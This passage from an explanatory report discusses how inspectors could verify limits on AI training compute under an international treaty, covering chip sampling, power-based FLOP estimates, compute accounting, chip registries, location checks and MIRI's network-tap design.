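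Rival states also have reason to distrust the chip's maker, which could sign software that skips the logging or build a hidden flaw into the chip for its own government. The RAND paper suggests taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scanning them with an electron microscope and comparing them with the published design. However, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the MIRI design, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. An electron microscope would probably miss this change because the circuits and layout stayed the same.

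MIRI therefore advises researchers to put very little effort into chips that two rival states can both trust. RAND's researchers would still develop them, because no outside instrument can show the code and data as directly. MIRI's advice seems right for a treaty that states want soon. A domestic regulator who trusts the manufacturer has an easier task and could use existing security features much earlier.

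### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's plan relies on copies of the weights that chips save as they work. A chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, sends a copy to the owner's storage and records a hash of it. The timing is random because a developer who knew it in advance could load different weights just before the copy was made.

An inspector later examines some of the chips, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for tampering. Shavit prefers physical inspection to remote reports because most attacks on hardware leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide.

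The inspector needs to find only one chip with a copy from the forbidden run. Suppose the run lasts for one inspection period of T days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip has such a copy is

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

where H is the compute of the run, a is the number of FLOP a chip can do per day, C is the number of chips in existence and f is the average number of copies a chip saves per day. To find at least one such chip with probability p, the inspector must examine

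n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips in each period. Shavit works through an example with 10 million chips worldwide, each with a peak speed of 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

1. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, takes about 1,270 chips if it is to finish in 30 days.
2. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of them will have at least one after 30 days.
3. About 1,210 of the 10 million chips therefore hold evidence, so q is 0.000121.
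4. For a 90% chance of finding one, n is about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year.

If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the checks would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Spreading the run over more months hardly helps the developer, because the developer then needs fewer chips but inspectors have more chances to examine each one.

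The table gives Shavit's results for H100s, which have a third of the speed assumed above and so need a third as many inspections.

| Compute of the run | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM, a Google model) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
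| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Sampling works best for the largest runs, which are the ones a treaty on the most advanced models would target. But the figure of 232 inspectors depends on several assumptions. A copy saved while a run is still below the limit, H, doesn't show a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. To catch runs that reach 10^25 FLOP, the inspector has to set H to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and make about 460,000 inspections.

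The number of inspections also grows with the number of chips. Shavit's figure of 10 million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but by one estimate Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Shavit also assumes that chips run at full speed. At 40% utilization, the same training run would need 2.5 times as many chips, so the number of inspections would fall from 232,000 to about 93,000.

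A bigger problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling. The built-in software can't easily distinguish this work from training, so Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Estimating operations from power

An inspector who doesn't trust a chip's log could measure the electricity the chip uses. Arithmetic takes energy, and so do moving data and keeping the machine switched on. After subtracting these other uses, the inspector can estimate

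FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − other overhead) / energy per FLOP

Suppose a job uses 600,000 joules above idle, of which 100,000 go to data movement and overhead. If a trillion operations take 5 joules, the job did about 10^17 FLOP.

In 2026 an experimenter tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from Nvidia, and then on two linked V100s, chips that developers once used to train leading models. Each workload trained a small transformer on random tokens. On the V100s, the experimenter ran 88 workloads ten times each, varying the network's width and depth and the length of the passages. The experimenter used two thirds of the workloads to set the constants in the formula and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The correct operation counts came from software that calculated them from the dimensions of the matrices.

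| Test | Error in the FLOP estimate |
|---|---|
| Jetson, 21 workloads | 4.5% on average |
| Two V100s: power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% (median) |
| Two V100s: power only | 12.9% (median) |
| Two V100s: small neural network in place of the formula | 10.4% (median) |
| Two V100s: workloads designed to mislead the estimator | About 25% (median), with a worst underestimate of 41% |

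The formula worked better with power alone, which is encouraging because a power meter is much easier to install than a device that reads traffic between chips.

Even the worst result would be useful if it held for large runs. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would register as about 1.8 × 10^26, which is enough to show that a developer's declaration of 9 × 10^25 was false. No method based on the weights is nearly as accurate. However, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 would register as 9.4 × 10^25 and appear to be under California's threshold.

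The experiment used two old chips, which are very different from a data centre with 100,000 new ones. The same person designed the estimator and the misleading workloads, and a well-funded team might find better ways to fool the estimator. The readings also came from the chips' own sensors, through software that a real developer would control. Another 2026 experiment used similar readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, assuming an honest operator.

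With independent meters, an inspector would not have to trust the chip's software, but would still need to know how much energy an operation takes. This depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how much data the chip moves. The weather also has a small effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of the run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A few meters could cover a whole building, but the inspector would then have to subtract the energy used for cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip is more accurate but might require changing the design of the servers.

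### Compute accounting

A power meter measures the work of a machine, not of a model. To get from one to the other, the inspector can add up everything the machines could have done and subtract what the developer has explained:

unexplained FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilization − declared FLOP

In the earlier example, a data centre with 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, runs for 100 days. At 40% utilization it can do 1.73 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the developer declares 9 × 10^25 for training a new model and 7 × 10^25 for running finished models for customers, and the inspector confirms both by repeating samples of the work. That leaves 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained.

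The unaccounted 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is far too little to train a second model from scratch past a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP, but the developer could have used it to continue training the declared model. That model could therefore have received up to 9 × 10^25 plus 1.3 × 10^25, or 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, during the 100 days. This is slightly over the limit, so the developer would need to account for a little more of the chips' time to prove compliance.

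The result depends heavily on utilization.

| Assumed utilization | Possible FLOP in 100 days | Unexplained FLOP | Most the declared model can have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.73 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 2.16 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.46 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 2.59 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 1.89 × 10^26 |

Utilization can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways an inspector can account for this: count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently, estimate operations from power, or check that power use over time matches the declared work.

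Assuming high efficiency makes it harder to hide work, but it can also make an honest developer look guilty. At 40% utilization, the declared training run would take 62.5 million chip-hours. If the developer's software reached only 30%, the run would have taken 83.3 million, and the inspector would find almost 21 million unexplained chip-hours. The RAND paper suggests helping such developers improve their software, possibly with compensation.

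Small amounts of unexplained compute can also add up. A developer who put 1.3 × 10^25 unexplained FLOP into training the same secret model every 100 days would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over two years. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total and know where the weights came from at the start of each period.

If some of the chips can't take part in a large training run, the inspector has less to account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text that users send and receive, but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. Minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough, and the inspector would not need to see any code.

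### Chips that nobody declared

Accounting for every hour of 50,000 known chips proves little if the developer has another 5,000 in a warehouse. At the same speed and 40% utilization, those 5,000 chips could do 10^25 FLOP in 58 days and 10^26 in 19 months. A developer could also combine smaller violations by doing part of the training on hidden chips and part in the unexplained hours of known ones. The RAND paper suggests setting the threshold for each violation at half the real limit, so that the two together stay below it.

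*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow them from the factory. Secret data centres are harder to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. A registry would give every chip a unique number and record its owner and location until it is destroyed, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the registered chips. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a treaty must specify which types of chip to track, but leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research.

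Chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 1,200 km at the speed of light, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Researchers have demonstrated this method with H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another machine can then send the reply.

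The United States may soon require something like this, though for a different reason. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department introduce location checks to stop chip smuggling to countries such as China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, as The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports, but Congress had not yet passed the package. The act would help a registry, but it would not measure what any chip computes.

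Any chip registry is least reliable for chips already sold. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's plan needs, and governments may not be able to find them all. An expert quoted by Transformer also describes smuggled shipments of up to 10,000 chips that go straight into a data centre. Inspectors can't reliably detect training runs small enough to use only these missing chips, at least until the chips wear out or become obsolete.

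### Six layers of evidence

The RAND paper combines these methods into six "layers". Inspectors would have to use each layer to determine whether the declared work took place, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres did anything else, and whether hidden ones exist. A cheat will exploit whichever check inspectors do worst, so a system with excellent power meters but no way to find hidden chips is still weak.

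| Layer | What it adds | Main cost | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most direct record of code and data | Possibly replacing millions of chips | The chip's designer and maker, and its defenses against its owner |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between machines | Devices for very fast connections, and secure computers to analyze the data | The taps and those computers |
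| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total use, to compare with repeated samples of declared work | Up to one sensor per chip, and secure computers | The sensors, and estimates of how efficiently the chips run |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from people who know about a violation | Low, apart from secure places to talk | That someone involved will come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Low | That a group of staff can't all lie convincingly |
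| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't need the developer's cooperation | Existing spy agencies, and more suspicion between states | The agency, whose evidence other states may be unable to check |

The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. Large models involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Developers could be required to send staff to regular private meetings with inspectors, so that nobody could tell which of them had reported something. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and as AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about the project.

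These layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat, because rigging a power meter or a chip design takes engineers, and any of them might reveal it. If two layers each had a 70% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, a violation would escape both 9% of the time. In practice the failures may not be independent, since someone who helps to defeat one layer may know how to defeat another.

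### Inspecting without trusting the same chip

Inspections can expose secrets, for example through a transmitter hidden in a sensor, and a developer won't give its weights or customers' messages to a rival government. The RAND paper proposes monitoring devices with simple, published designs that both sides examine. The inspector would supply and run the computers for the analysis, and the developer would guard the exits of the room they are in.

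MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid any digital device that both sides have to trust. It works in four steps:

1. A splitter copies the data that enter and leave a group of AI servers through an optical cable. It consists of glass fibers fused together, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope.
2. A network tap turns the copy into hashes and sends only those to the inspector. The developer keeps the data, with a list of the jobs they belong to, and calculates the hashes too, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
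3. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The developer loads the matching data into a sealed room in the same building.
4. At least three computers in that room, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, repeat the work separately. The system releases a result only if they agree.

The tap is based on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes that processors belonging to rival parties check each other's hashes. This design provides evidence only about known machines, so detecting hidden ones requires other methods.

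Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of records. After 3,000 checks without a false record, the inspector can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. If each record covers the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records in the earlier example would cover about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.17% of a 10^26 FLOP limit. MIRI wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are goals, not estimates from a working system.

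Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models because the chips exchange far more data. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes per second, so a tap that recorded all of it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors would have to either place taps around the entire training cluster or record only random samples from the fast connections inside it. They would also have to stop the developer from bypassing the taps, for example by sending data by radio or through the power cables.

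As with cryptographic proofs, a failed check could mean either cheating or a hardware error. MIRI proposes that states agree in advance on how to investigate, in stages that each require more disclosure.

MIRI tries to identify every workload because it considers a FLOP total too coarse for the agreements it has in mind, such as a ban on certain uses of approved models. A treaty that only capped compute could work with less detail, but it would need good compute accounting. In its draft, MIRI leaves that accounting to work that other researchers have not yet published.

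### What exists today

Most of the parts needed for a system to monitor AI training already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and Frankfurt's exchange used 60 devices to record its trading traffic. But nobody has built a complete monitoring system or tested one against a state. According to MIRI, nobody has yet made one of the components, a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic using fixed circuits rather than software.

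The pilots so far have tested narrower claims. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, to run safety tests using Confidential Computing without exposing confidential information. This pilot did not measure training compute, but it shows that a developer and an outside examiner can use such hardware together when both cooperate.

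In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that most verification methods still needed years of research, although inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Little funding has gone to this research. Work on one family of monitoring hardware received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2–10 million for related work in 2025. According to the RAND paper, a determined state could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the outside sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

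The power experiments could move to a realistic scale sooner. They need readings from large runs whose true compute is known, which AI companies may be unwilling to share. Publicly funded projects have less reason to withhold them. Apertus, for example, was trained on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and its developers published both its weights and its training data.
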